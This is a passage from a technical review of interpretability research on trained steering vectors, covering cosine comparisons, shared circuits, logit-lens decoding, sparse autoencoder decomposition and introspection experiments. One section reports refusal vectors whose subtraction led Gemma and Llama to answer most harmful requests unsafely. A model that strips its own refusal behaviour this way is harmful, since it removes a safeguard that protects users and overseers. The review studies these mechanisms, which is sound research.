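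None of these vectors came from training on the model's output, so the experiment doesn't test trained vectors directly. But Bhalla and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the two recipes. They suggest that autoencoders, probes and differences of means may favour information about tokens the model has already read, while the lenses pick out information about the next token.

The method also weakens these results somewhat. Bhalla and colleagues counted an intervention as a success if the topic word appeared in the text, so two successful interventions could have had different effects. Autoencoders, probes and differences of means needed much larger changes to succeed. Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the directions compared were the whole change from the original activation, including this error, which probably lowered the cosines.

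### Refusal vectors that share a circuit

Cheng and colleagues traced the routes by which three refusal vectors at the same layer affect the model's output. They computed one as a difference of means and trained the other two with Adam. They trained the next-token vector to minimize the usual loss on target texts, and the preference vector to raise the probability of the wanted response in each pair relative to the unwanted one. They made all three for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, but only the difference of means for Qwen 3 8B, so the comparison with trained vectors covers two models.

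Adding one of these vectors should make a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it should make the model comply with harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model did not refuse and the percentage of harmful requests to which it gave an answer that a judge model classified as unsafe.

| Vector | Gemma, harmless (added) | Gemma, harmful (subtracted) | Llama, harmless (added) | Llama, harmful (subtracted) |
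|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| Difference of means | 0 | 80 | 3 | 85 |
| Next-token | 3 | 84 | 0 | 83 |
| Preference | 0 | 80 | 0 | 81 |

The three vectors work about equally well, yet their cosines with each other were only 0.10 to 0.42.

Cheng and colleagues traced each vector's route through the model by treating the model as a network of connections between attention layers, MLPs and the final output. They estimated how much each connection contributed to favoring the steered model's next token over the unsteered model's, then assembled a circuit from the connections that contributed most. They tested the circuit by running the steered model with all other connections held at their unsteered values. For the difference of means, a circuit of about 10% of the connections in Gemma and 11% in Llama preserved 85% of the steering effect.

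The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the other two, whereas random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10%. Vectors with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42 can therefore work through largely the same parts of a model.

However, the trained vectors were not independent of the contrastive one. Cheng and colleagues trained them on examples of a model complying with harmful requests, which they produced by steering the model with the difference of means. The trained vectors therefore partly learned to imitate the contrastive one. This makes it less surprising that they shared circuits with it, but more surprising that their cosines with it were low.

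Random circuits are also an easy baseline to beat. Any vector that makes a model refuse must influence the components that produce the words of a refusal, so two successful vectors would probably share part of a circuit even if one of them reached those components by a route the model doesn't normally use. A better test of whether trained vectors encode the model's concepts would be to compare their circuits with the one the model uses when it refuses without steering.

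The same experiments give some evidence that the vectors share a small active part. Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of each vector's coordinates to zero in Gemma, and 96% in Llama, and kept most of the steering effect. In the most extreme case, they kept only 9 of the 3,072 coordinates in Llama's difference-of-means vector, and its success on a further set of harmful requests fell by only about 5%. The remaining coordinates coincided across the three vectors more often than chance would predict. They interpret this as the methods finding the same small subspace, which produces most of the steering effect, and differing elsewhere, much as t and c do in the five-coordinate example.

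Some of this agreement follows from keeping only the coordinates with a large average gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's choice between steered and unsteered tokens is to each coordinate. That sensitivity depends largely on the model and the behaviour, so this procedure would tend to keep similar coordinates for any vector that causes refusal.

### Vectors trained at different layers

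The mathematics vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained one layer at a time gave similar accuracy at many layers. An early vector might therefore turn into the later ones as it passes through the model. To check, they measured how each vector shifted the activations at every later layer and compared that shift with the vector trained there. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shift caused by the layer-10 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the vector trained at layer 11, 0.21 with the one at layer 15, and 0.09 with the one at layer 19.

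The vectors' effects were much more alike at the end of the network. For each vector, Sinii and colleagues averaged the shift in the final activations over their dataset. The average shifts from any two layers except the last had a cosine of at least 0.75, and they formed two clusters, layers 0–17 and layers 18–26. The shift from the last-layer vector, which mostly makes the model begin with "To", had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest.

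The shared reward alone doesn't explain why these vectors' effects converge, because the last-layer vector was trained with the same reward and produced a different shift. Comparing averages makes the agreement look stronger than it is for individual tokens. At the final layer, the shift at a single token had an average cosine with the overall mean shift of 0.70 for the layer-10 vector and 0.41 for the layer-1 vector.

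Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. The low cosines are weak evidence for this. Once the shift caused by an early vector has passed through several layers, it is a difference between activations, like a contrastive direction. It contains everything those layers added in response to the vector, including parts that don't affect the output. A vector trained at the later layer comes from the gradient, so the two could have a low cosine even if they worked in the same way. But when Sinii and colleagues trained further vectors at layers 14 and 15 and required them to be perpendicular to the original, accuracy fell, so the direction does matter on this task.

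## Reading trained vectors as words with the logit lens

The logit lens compares a trained vector with the words in the model's vocabulary, because comparing it with other vectors doesn't show what it means. The resulting word lists make sense for a few trained vectors and look like nonsense for others. Even a clear list can be misleading, since a vector may resemble a word only because it raises that word's probability.

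### Ranking tokens against a vector

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii and colleagues rank tokens by the cosine similarity between the steering vector v and each token's row of the unembedding matrix. Suppose v = (1, 2, 0) and the vocabulary has three tokens, "cautious" with row (1, 1, 0), "thrill" with row (−1, 0, 1) and "the" with row (3, 0, 4). The dot products with v are 3, −1 and 3, and the cosines are 0.95, −0.32 and 0.27. The dot product is what v adds to a token's logit, so this vector raises "cautious" and "the" equally. The cosine ranks "cautious" much higher because it also divides by the length of each row, and the row for "the" is longer. This makes cosine a better measure of which tokens v resembles, but a worse measure of v's effect on the logits.

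At the last layer, the dot products almost exactly equal the changes in the logits, because only the final normalization follows. At an earlier layer, adding v also changes what the later layers add to the stream. If U is the unembedding matrix and r is the total of those changes, the logits change by Uv + Ur, and the lens shows only Uv. A vector in the middle of the network could affect the logits entirely through r. Its token list would then be meaningless even if the vector represented a concept perfectly.

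Every vector, even a random one, has ten nearest tokens, so it helps to know how near they would be by chance. Gemma 3 12B has 3,840 dimensions and about 262,000 tokens. The cosine between a random vector and one token's row is typically about 0.016 in size, but the largest of all 262,000 should be about 0.074, and the tenth largest about 0.064. These estimates treat the rows as independent, but many rows resemble each other, so the true figures are probably a little lower.

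### Two vectors for the same behaviour

*Interim Research Report*, a 2025 post by Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, compares two layer-22 vectors that make Gemma 3 12B choose the safe option, one derived from a LoRA and the other trained directly. The table lists the tokens most similar to each vector.

| LoRA-derived vector | Cosine | Trained vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 降低 (Chinese, "reduce") | 0.100 | titleImageUrl | 0.064 |
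| cautious | 0.082 | ˇ (an accent mark) | 0.064 |
| limiting | 0.082 | 旋 (Chinese, "revolve") | 0.060 |
| cautions | 0.080 | 降低 (Chinese, "reduce") | 0.059 |
| dissu (as in "dissuade") | 0.080 | дый (Russian fragment) | 0.059 |
| जद (Hindi, "if, when") | 0.079 | KJ | 0.058 |
| ಕಡಿಮೆ (Kannada, "less") | 0.078 | скачать (Russian, "download") | 0.058 |
| 減少 (Japanese, "reduction") | 0.078 | 舞蹈 (Chinese, "dance") | 0.058 |
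| reduced | 0.077 | 착 (Korean syllable) | 0.057 |
| reduction | 0.076 | JDBC | 0.056 |

The LoRA-derived list is easy to read. The least similar tokens include "thrilling", "thrill" and "exhilarating". Wang and colleagues published a similar list for their own version of this vector, although its tenth token was "clarinet". Both lists contain more words for reduction than for caution, so someone who didn't know the training task might have guessed that the vector meant "decrease".

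This is good evidence for the concept reading, because training did not directly reward the LoRA for favouring these words. Every correct answer was a single letter, A or B, and the safe option's letter was random, so making the model more likely to write "cautious" would not have lowered the loss. The words probably appear because the direction that helps the model pick safe options is related to its direction for caution and reduction.

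The trained vector's list is mostly fragments, and its cosines are no higher than a random vector's. The two lists share only the Chinese word for "reduce". There is also a hint of the expected opposite at the bottom of the ranking, where "intrigue", "intoxicating" and "zest" appear among words such as "postage" and "cordless".

A trained vector can contain a readable direction and still produce a list that looks like noise. The two vectors here have a cosine of about 0.5, so about a quarter of the trained vector's squared length lies along the LoRA-derived vector. The trained vector's cosine with each word should then be about half the LoRA-derived vector's, which gives 0.05 for "reduce" and about 0.04 for the other nine words. If the rest of the trained vector pointed in a random direction, it would shift each of these figures up or down by about 0.014. A word needed a cosine of 0.056 to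 reach the trained vector's top ten, so one or two of the ten words should have appeared there, and one did.

Some of the noise may come from the random starting vector. Wang and colleagues used no weight decay, so nothing in training specifically removed the parts of it that didn't affect the output. Applying the lens directly to these vectors is also slightly wrong, because it skips the normalization step that rescales their coordinates before they reach the residual stream. But the LoRA-derived vector has the same problem, so the skipped step doesn't explain why its list is so much clearer.

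### How often the lists are readable

Wang and colleagues also counted by hand how many of the top ten tokens at layers 20 to 29 were related to risk for the risky vectors and to safety for the safe ones. The LoRA-derived vectors were interpretable at many layers, and the share of relevant tokens fell roughly as the LoRAs became less effective. The researchers found the directly trained vectors less interpretable but wrote that these "still contain many interpretable top tokens", which is more favourable than the trained list above suggests.

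The link between readable tokens and effective layers suggests that the LoRAs work best where they learn a direction related to risk. However, the researchers knew which kind of word they were looking for, and each list has only ten tokens, so one generous judgement changes a layer's score by ten percentage points. In a blind test, someone would pick out the lists about risk from a set that also included lists from vectors for other tasks.

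The LoRA-derived vectors for the other tasks did not appear interpretable. The top tokens for the Tokyo vector, from the locations task, included "teger", "URI", "engender" and "arrer", and none related to Japan or cities. One likely reason is that the lens favours information about the next token, as Bhalla and colleagues suggested. In the locations task, the model has to connect the code name to a city, and the next word after the code name is rarely "Tokyo". A vector could make that connection without resembling the row for "Tokyo", so the unreadable list doesn't favour either the concept view or the fine-tune view.

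### Topics named by a language model

Sinii and colleagues applied the lens to the vectors they had trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had one vector per layer, they took the 50 tokens most similar to each vector. They asked GPT-o3, an OpenAI language model, to translate the non-English tokens and suggest the main topics uniting the largest groups of tokens.

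| Layer | Topic | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Source code and software testing | tostring, ComponentFixture, .SQL |
| 2 | People and places | Antonio, Pelosi, Switzerland |
| 17 | Accuracy, validation and logical necessity | correctness, precision, deriving |
| 30 | Causal and contrastive connectives | because, therefore, however |

They suggest that the programming terms appear because code and formal mathematics have similar structures, and that the names appear because many school problems are about named people in named places. They think the model uses the middle layers to check each step, and the words at layer 30 to tie statements together. They call the vectors "highly interpretable".

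The explanations for layer 2 are weak. Someone who has seen the list could link almost any topic to word problems, and "Pelosi" is an unlikely name for a child in a word problem. The lens is also least reliable at layer 2, because 29 more layers process the vector before the model writes anything.

The labelling method makes all of these topics hard to trust without a control. GPT-o3 is prompted to name topics that unite the tokens, so it will probably name some for any list. Random vectors should also produce groups of related words, because tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar rows. Llama 3.1 has 4,096 dimensions and about 128,000 tokens, so a given token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 50 for a random vector, which requires a cosine of roughly 0.05. But if "because" has a cosine of 0.06 with the vector, and its row has a cosine of 0.5 with the row for its Chinese translation,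 the translation's chance rises to about 5%. A few words with several synonyms or translations can therefore be enough to produce a topic by chance.

A simple control would be to give GPT-o3 the top 50 tokens for random vectors, using the same prompt, and see how often it finds equally convincing topics. Another would be to ask a judge to match the token lists to the layers or tasks they came from. Sinii and colleagues report neither control, but they acknowledge that the logit lens doesn't show what later layers do to a vector, and they recommend probes, causal interventions and circuit analysis.

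The connectives at layer 30 are the most believable of the four groups, because only one layer follows and the words are common in written solutions. But if writing "therefore" or "because" leads to more correct answers, reinforcement learning will reward a vector that only makes those words more likely. The connectives therefore fit the fine-tune reading at least as well as the concept reading. The words about correctness at layer 17 are harder to explain as a direct push on the output, so they are better evidence for a concept if the apparent topic is real. Showing that the vector makes the model check its work would still require measuring how often the model does so with and without the vector.

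### Testing what the last-layer vector does

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues decoded the vector they had trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its top token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. The best match for a random vector in this model would be about 0.075. The top ten also included "So", "For" and several variants of "To", such as ".To" and "-to".

They then measured how the vector changed the probability of every token at every position in the model's answers to 1,000 mathematics problems. The largest increases were again for "To", nearly all at the first word of the answer. The vector pushes equally toward "To" at every position, but this raises its probability mainly where "To" is already a plausible next word, as at the start of a solution.

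The vector raised accuracy by about 15 points when the model sampled its answers and 14 when it always chose the most likely token. Appending "To" to the prompt, without the vector, recovered about three quarters of the gain in both cases.

This case clearly favours the fine-tune reading, because the vector mostly chooses an opening word, and the model does the mathematics that follows without further help from it. The vector still does well on two tests one might use to identify a concept, readability and repeatability. It is easy to decode, and training on another dataset, open-s1, again produced a vector that promoted "To" at the start of the answer.

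In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector was less effective and less clear. With sampling, it added only 3 points, about a fifth of the gain from full fine-tuning. Its closest tokens were "final" and "Step", with similarities of 0.12 and 0.11, compared with about 0.07 for a random vector's best match. "Format" and "solution" were also in the top ten.

"Final" ranked first in the logit lens, but the probability of "Step" rose most, mainly at the start of the answer. So the lens does not fully predict what the model will write, even at the last layer, where no later layers can alter the vector's effect. How much a token's probability changes also depends on the length of its row in the unembedding matrix and on how likely the token already was.

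Appending "Step" to the prompt improved the untrained Llama model too. When the model always chose the most likely token, the added word worked better than the vector, which had almost no effect. Sinii and colleagues think this may be because the vector's effect can't be limited to the first word, so it also disturbs later steps.

### The vector one layer earlier

The vector trained at Qwen's second-to-last layer raised the model's score by about 23 points, 8 more than the last-layer vector did. Only one layer remains to process the vector, so Sinii and colleagues could work out which parts of that layer were responsible for the gain. They added the trained vector at different points and measured how much of the gain remained.

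When they added the vector after the whole layer, so that it could only affect the logits directly, accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector. When they added it between attention and the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain. Attention contributed the rest through a single head. Adding the vector to the input of the values in head 1 restored the full effect, while adding it to the input of any one head's queries or keys made little difference.

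This doesn't mean that the vector relies on attention to move information between tokens. Let aᵢⱼ be the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, xⱼ the input at token j, and W the head's value matrix. With v added to the values at every token, the head's output at token i becomes

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ + v)W = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼW + vW

because the shares add up to 1. The head adds the constant vW wherever it looks, so it only converts one constant vector into another before the MLP receives it. (The calculation ignores the normalization before attention.) If this is right, a vector added after attention should be able to do the same job. Sinii and colleagues trained one there, and it reached 38.8%, compared with 36.9% for the original.

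They conclude that the vector works in two ways, by changing the logits directly and by interacting with the MLP. The MLP does most of the processing within the layer. But the direct effect may still account for more of the total gain, because adding the vector after the layer kept roughly 15 of the 23 points, about the same gain as the last-layer vector achieved.

The changes in token probabilities were more varied than at the last layer. The vector still promoted "To" at the start, but elsewhere it promoted words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". It also promoted newlines and the symbol that begins a Python comment. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the process words may stop the model from ending its answer too early. They found these patterns by comparing the steered and unsteered models' probabilities, which include the MLP's response,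 which the logit lens would have left out.

The result for Llama was less clear. Adding its second-to-last-layer vector after the whole layer again worked about as well as the last-layer vector, which had about a third of the gain. Adding the same vector between attention and the MLP kept about 70% of the gain. No single head accounted for the rest, so several heads probably contribute together. A vector trained to be added after attention did equally well, at 19.9% against 20.1%. This shows that a vector can succeed without that attention step, but the original vector may still have relied on it.

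These experiments don't settle whether the vector encodes a concept or acts as a small fine-tune. Part of its effect is the same preference for an opening word, which fits the fine-tune reading. The MLP's response could mean that the vector uses a direction the model already has for working through a problem. Showing this would require evidence that the MLP receives a similar input when the unsteered model writes a careful solution.

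### Predicting where steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026) applies the lens to a model's activations instead of to the steering vector. It measures how often the lens ranks the right answer first at each layer, using prompts with known one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". It then tries to steer the model towards one particular answer. Across 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", the lens's highest accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

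Some of this correlation comes from pairs where neither the lens nor steering worked at all. Among pairs where the lens was more than 10% accurate, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The result arises because steering in these experiments succeeds when it raises the probability of one token, and the lens measures how closely the activations line up with the unembedding rows for such tokens. The exceptions fit this explanation. For odd and even numbers, the lens was correct up to 27% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, but steering barely worked. When applied to the steering vector itself, the lens ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens.

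The ordinary logit lens was better than the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, at choosing where to steer Gemma-2-2B. It picked the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so for only one. The tuned lens detected answers two to five layers earlier, so it is better at finding when an answer becomes available, but the ordinary lens comes closer to measuring how a vector added at a given layer will change the output.

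None of this evidence covers trained vectors, because every steering vector in the study was a difference of means. One comparison is labeled "trained", but the label refers to a classifier that chose the layer, not to a vector trained on the model's output.

There are also signs that the rule would not carry over. In the April study, the lens's accuracy was zero for the first 70–80% of the layers in all four transformers in the main comparison, and steering towards factual answers at Gemma-2-2B's middle layer had almost no effect. Yet Sinii and colleagues' best mathematics vectors were in the middle of the network, and even one at Qwen's first layer raised accuracy from 14% to 35%. Wang and colleagues got their best results for the function 3x + 2 at layer 2 of Gemma 3 12B. The tasks and most of the models are different, so these results don't contradict the April study. But they show that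 a trained vector can work well far from the output, where many later layers can still transform it and its token list is least informative about what it does.

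## Breaking trained vectors into sparse autoencoder features

The logit lens describes a vector only in terms of the next token, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has features for many other things, such as medical language or apologies. Feeding the steering vector to an SAE to see which features become active gives misleading results. Better methods exist, though researchers have mostly applied them to contrastive directions.

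### What the encoder does to a steering vector

An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into amounts of features, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature can have a negative amount. Training brings ĥ close to h on the model's real activations.

In *Activation Steering with SAEs* (2024), Conmy and Nanda reported that a single SAE feature for anger steered GPT-2 XL better than an existing anger vector, but that the SAE's reconstruction of a wedding vector steered it slightly worse than the original vector.

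Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two reasons why this approach misleads. One is that their steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's bias determined nearly all of the SAE's output. They computed this contrastive vector for corrigibility (accepting correction) from 340 pairs of prompts in Gemma 2 2B. When they fed the SAE the steering vector and then a vector of zeros, four of the five strongest features were the same for both. The strongest had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros.

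Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this. A model's activations contain default components that are present for any text, and the SAE learns biases that cancel them. Subtracting one activation from another removes these components, but the encoder still adds the biases.

The other problem is that a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it can contain negative amounts of a feature, which the encoder turns into zeros. Of the features that were active on either positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should contain negative amounts of them.

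A small example shows both problems. Suppose an SAE has a feature for defiance, with direction d₁ = (1, 0), and one for rain, with direction d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Every activation also contains a default component c, which is perpendicular to d₁ and has a dot product of −5 with d₂. The SAE has learned a bias of 5 for rain to cancel it. The positive text contains 1 unit of defiance, the negative text contains 3, and neither mentions rain. If the encoder uses the same two directions, it gives these results:

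| Input | Defiance before ReLU | Rain before ReLU | Amounts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive activation, d₁ + c | 1 | −0.8 | (1, 0) |
| Negative activation, 3d₁ + c | 3 | −2.4 | (3, 0) |
| Steering vector, −2d₁ | −2 | 6.6 | (0, 6.6) |
| Zero vector | 0 | 5 | (0, 5) |

The encoder decomposes both texts correctly but not the difference between them. The steering vector removes 2 units of defiance, but the encoder outputs 6.6 units of rain. The bias contributes 5 of these. The other 1.6 appear because the defiance and rain directions have a negative cosine, so moving away from defiance moves towards rain. Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of features like this, with a cosine of −0.82. One was active on the negative prompts but had a value of zero in the decomposition, while the other appeared in the decomposition despite rarely being active on either kind of prompt.

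They suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. In the example this gives (1, 0) − (3, 0) = (−2, 0), which is correct.

### Why trained vectors are harder

A trained vector has the same trouble with the encoder's bias, and there is no pair of activations to encode separately. It may also lie outside what the SAE can describe. If an SAE reconstructs two activations p and n well, then

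p − n ≈ W_dec (f(p) − f(n))

so their difference has at least an approximate description in SAE features, provided that negative amounts are allowed. Nothing guarantees this for a vector that gradient descent found.

Makelov and colleagues' toy network is an extreme case. Its activations are always (x, 0, x), so an SAE trained on them for positive x would need only one feature, along (1, 0, 1). The trained vector was (0, 1.6, 0.8), which adds 4 to the output. The closest multiple of that feature is (0.4, 0, 0.4), which adds only 0.4. The SAE would have no feature for the second unit, because that unit was always 0 in its training data.

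SAEs usually have many more features than the model has dimensions, so they can approximate almost any vector if they use enough features. The number of features needed is therefore more informative than whether an approximation exists. *Line of Sight* uses this number to judge whether an SAE contains a given concept. It searches by gradient descent for a small set of features whose combination has a high cosine similarity with the concept's vector. For a trained vector, a useful control would be the number of features needed to approximate a random vector.

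Researchers can also replace the missing pair by encoding an ordinary activation h and the steered activation h + v, then subtracting the first encoding from the second. The bias is present in both, so it mostly cancels. But the result depends on the text. In the example above, starting from the negative text gives the right answer, −2 units of defiance. Starting from a text with no defiance (h = c) gives 1.6 units of rain, because there is no defiance to remove. Researchers would therefore have to try this on varied text, including text that contains whatever the vector suppresses.

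### Fitting features to a vector

Gradient pursuit uses the SAE's feature directions but not its encoder. It adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that best matches the part of the vector still unexplained, and then readjusts the amount of each feature chosen so far. It stops when it reaches a set number of features.

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* used gradient pursuit to break steering vectors for Phi-3 Mini into sparse autoencoder features. For a refusal direction, it picked two features that were both active on refusals, one of them more on apologies. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the averages gave the same two features, which makes the result more believable. The two-feature version controlled refusal better than the original direction, although the test used only 100 samples and results got worse with more or fewer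 features. For sycophancy, one of the three features seemed to respond to multiple-choice answers, and the reconstructed vector steered less well than the original.

The post also tried MELBO, Mack and Turner's method for training vectors without a target behaviour. One vector, trained at layer 10 on a multiplication question, made answers begin with an asterisk. The researchers took the activations it produced at layer 20, subtracted the average activations produced by the other trained vectors, and decomposed the difference. This avoids the need for a natural pair, but it describes the vector's effect ten layers later rather than the vector itself. The two features they found were active on worked arithmetic. Steering with one had no interesting effect, and steering with the other turned instructions into arithmetic problems. Neither feature explains the asterisk, and the researchers called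 these results weak.

Another approach fits the vector's effect instead of its direction. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) studied task vectors, which are average activations from prompts that show a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small". Adding a task vector to a prompt without examples makes the model do the task. Feeding these vectors to the encoder gave mostly irrelevant features, and gradient pursuit couldn't preserve the effect with only a few features.

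They therefore started from the encoder's amounts θ and trained them to minimise

L(θ) = −log P(answer | prompt; v_θ) + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

where v_θ is the vector rebuilt from θ, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalises using many features. This cut the number of active features by 50–80% while keeping the vector's effect. Some of the remaining features were clearly about the task. A feature for antonyms was active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym, and adding one such feature usually helped with only one task or with closely related ones.

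This method should work for trained vectors too, because it needs only a loss on the output. But the first term of that loss is the same one used to train a steering vector, so the method produces a new trained vector built from SAE features, which could have the same effect as the original through a different mechanism. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* warns that there is no canonical way to write an arbitrary vector in SAE features. Kharlapenko and colleagues' best evidence that the model uses these features for the tasks is therefore that they are active on relevant text without steering, rather than that the rebuilt vector works.

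### Building the vector from features

If the goal is a readable vector, one can build it from features in the first place. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, train a vector v that contains an amount for each feature of an existing SAE. Steering replaces h with

Dec(ReLU(Enc(h) + v)) + (h − Dec(Enc(h)))

where Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder. The second part restores whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Amounts in v can be negative, but because of the ReLU they can remove a feature only if it is present. The change to h therefore depends on the input, so it is no longer equivalent to a constant bias term.

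One experiment compared YaPO with an ordinary vector trained on a similar loss, using both to make Gemma 2 2B prefer answers that fit a particular country. On multiple-choice questions about Portuguese-speaking countries, YaPO scored 41.7%, the ordinary trained vector 28.9% and the unsteered model 24.1%. A contrastive direction, which needs no training, scored 41.0%, so training was hardly necessary. The ordinary trained vector did best when the model wrote free answers about the same countries.

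YaPO also trained much faster. Bounhar and colleagues attribute this to cleaner features, but YaPO also trains many more parameters, which could explain the speed. Their loss doesn't penalise using many features, so the trained vector may not be limited to a few. Accuracy and training speed also can't show whether the features with the largest values are related to the country.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) limits the number of features directly. It approximates the objective for a list of amounts z as

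tᵀz + ½ zᵀQz

where t measures how quickly each feature changes the objective and Q how those effects curve and interact. For a chosen set of features, the best amounts are −Q⁻¹t. The short list is readable by construction and allows negative amounts. But t comes from the gradient, so this method, like ordinary training, favours features for their effect on the output.

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from contrastive vectors for Llama 3 8B, computed from only 50 pairs of texts, and edits them. A language model judged whether the features that were more active on the positive texts had descriptions related to the behaviour. It rejected 93.6% of them as noise, and the vectors captured only 42.2% of the relevant features. Subtracting the rejected features and adding related ones that were missing raised the share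 of sycophantic answers from 20% to 34%. The edit improved steering on all five behaviours, though each had 50 test questions, so a single answer changes a score by two points. Even a contrastive direction that works can therefore consist mostly of features that look irrelevant, so irrelevant features in a trained vector are weak evidence that it is a very small fine-tune.

### A trained vector for reporting injected concepts

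*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the most detailed decoding of a trained vector so far. It adds a contrastive direction for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and tests whether the model can detect the injected thought and identify the concept. Gemma 3 27B sometimes does both, and in the main setup it never reports an injection when there is none.

The researchers then trained a second vector to improve these reports. They added it to the output of an MLP, which makes it a bias term, and trained it on 400 concepts. When a concept was injected, the target text was "yes" followed by the injected word. When there was no injection, it was a statement that the model detected nothing. On 100 new concepts, the best vector, at layer 29, raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points. The share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept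 rose by 54.7 points, and false reports stayed at zero.

Comparing the trained vector directly with a sparse autoencoder's feature directions avoids the encoder's bias. The closest matches were features for function words and punctuation, with no apparent connection to thoughts or introspection. The logit lens instead showed a general "YES" direction that became prominent around layers 33 to 36.

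A constant push towards "yes" can greatly increase correct reports while adding few false ones, if the model already distinguishes cases with an injected concept from cases without one. For example, if the log-odds of "yes" are −1 with an injected concept and −8 without one, the probabilities are 27% and 0.03%. Adding 3 to both log-odds raises the probabilities to 88% and 0.7%.

Gemma does seem to distinguish them. Without the trained vector, a group of later MLP features promotes the answer "no" by default, and injecting a concept suppresses these features. Restoring the top 200 to their normal level cut detection by about three quarters. With the trained vector, the most important of these features was suppressed, and the injected concept affected the answer more through features in the last few layers.

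The SAE and the logit lens disagreed because they measure different things. Matching a vector against SAE directions shows which features it changes most, whereas the logit lens is closer to showing which changes affect the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* combines the two by multiplying

(∂L/∂A)·(∂A/∂s)

for each feature, where A is the feature's activation, s is the steering strength and L is the output being explained. If steering moves one feature by 10 units, each worth 0.01 to the output, that feature contributes 0.1. A feature that moves by only 1 unit, worth 2, contributes 2. Ranking features by how much they move would put them in the wrong order. The researchers applied this method to the injected concepts, with the trained vector present in the background, so it shows how the vector changes a concept's route to the answer but doesn't fully decompose the vector itself.

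The paper concludes that the vector "primarily induces a conditional, more assertive reporting style" and that it does not change the underlying mechanism. Three results support this. The vector helps even when the concept is injected at a later layer than the vector, and the layers where injection works best stay much the same. The vector also makes answers to questions about introspection much shorter, while answers to ordinary prompts hardly change.

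Tests of related abilities support this conclusion. The vector barely changed how well the model detected hallucinations in dialogue or question answering. With the vector, the model recognised text that someone else had written in its place 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%. It also mentioned a hint that had changed its answer less often, with the rate falling from 37.5% to 21.5% on one benchmark and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. Its responses on both benchmarks were about half as long as before. The researchers suspect that training on short target sentences made the vector push the model towards short, confident answers.

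A push towards "yes" can't explain the vector's whole effect, though. When the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that the model had detected a thought, the vector still raised the rate of naming the right concept by 21.9 points. Assertiveness may contribute to this gain too, but the vector might also make information about the concept easier for later layers to use.

This evidence favours reading the vector as a very small fine-tune, even though the model already had the ability it brings out. Nothing in the decoding looks like a concept of introspection, and the improvement did not carry over to the related tests, as better self-knowledge should have.

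### Asking the model what a vector means

Another way to interpret a vector is to add it to a model's activations and ask the model to describe it. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* did this for the refusal direction and got descriptions such as "refusing to deal with a situation." At high strength, the model refused to describe it. Trained vectors would often interfere with the description too, because they change what the model writes.

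The injected-concept experiments are a more careful version of the same idea, since the researchers know which concept each vector stands for. But a model may name the concept correctly just because the vector makes that word more likely, as a vector for "bread" added at a late layer might. The logit lens has the same weakness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models can notice an injection but often make up which concept was injected.

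The vectors in these descriptions were not trained on a target output. The introspection vector was trained, but it helped the model describe other vectors, and the researchers did not ask the model to describe the introspection vector itself. In the closest attempt, the researchers asked Phi-3 about the two SAE features from the reconstruction of the MELBO vector that produced asterisks. The answers included "no" for one feature and "calculate" for the other. Wang, Engels and colleagues, and Bozoukov and colleagues, asked models steered with trained vectors about the models' own behaviour, not about the vectors.

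A fair test could use trained vectors for many different tasks and have a judge match each vector's description to its task. The judge would need to match these descriptions more accurately than descriptions based on the steered model's ordinary answers, because otherwise they might only reflect the vector's visible effects.

### Wanted and unwanted parts of one vector

A steering vector can have more than one meaning. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 16 features and no decoder bias on thousands of differences between activations, so steering vectors were the kind of input it was trained on. Such an SAE can have a separate feature for "less defiance", so it doesn't need to use a negative amount of a "defiance" feature.

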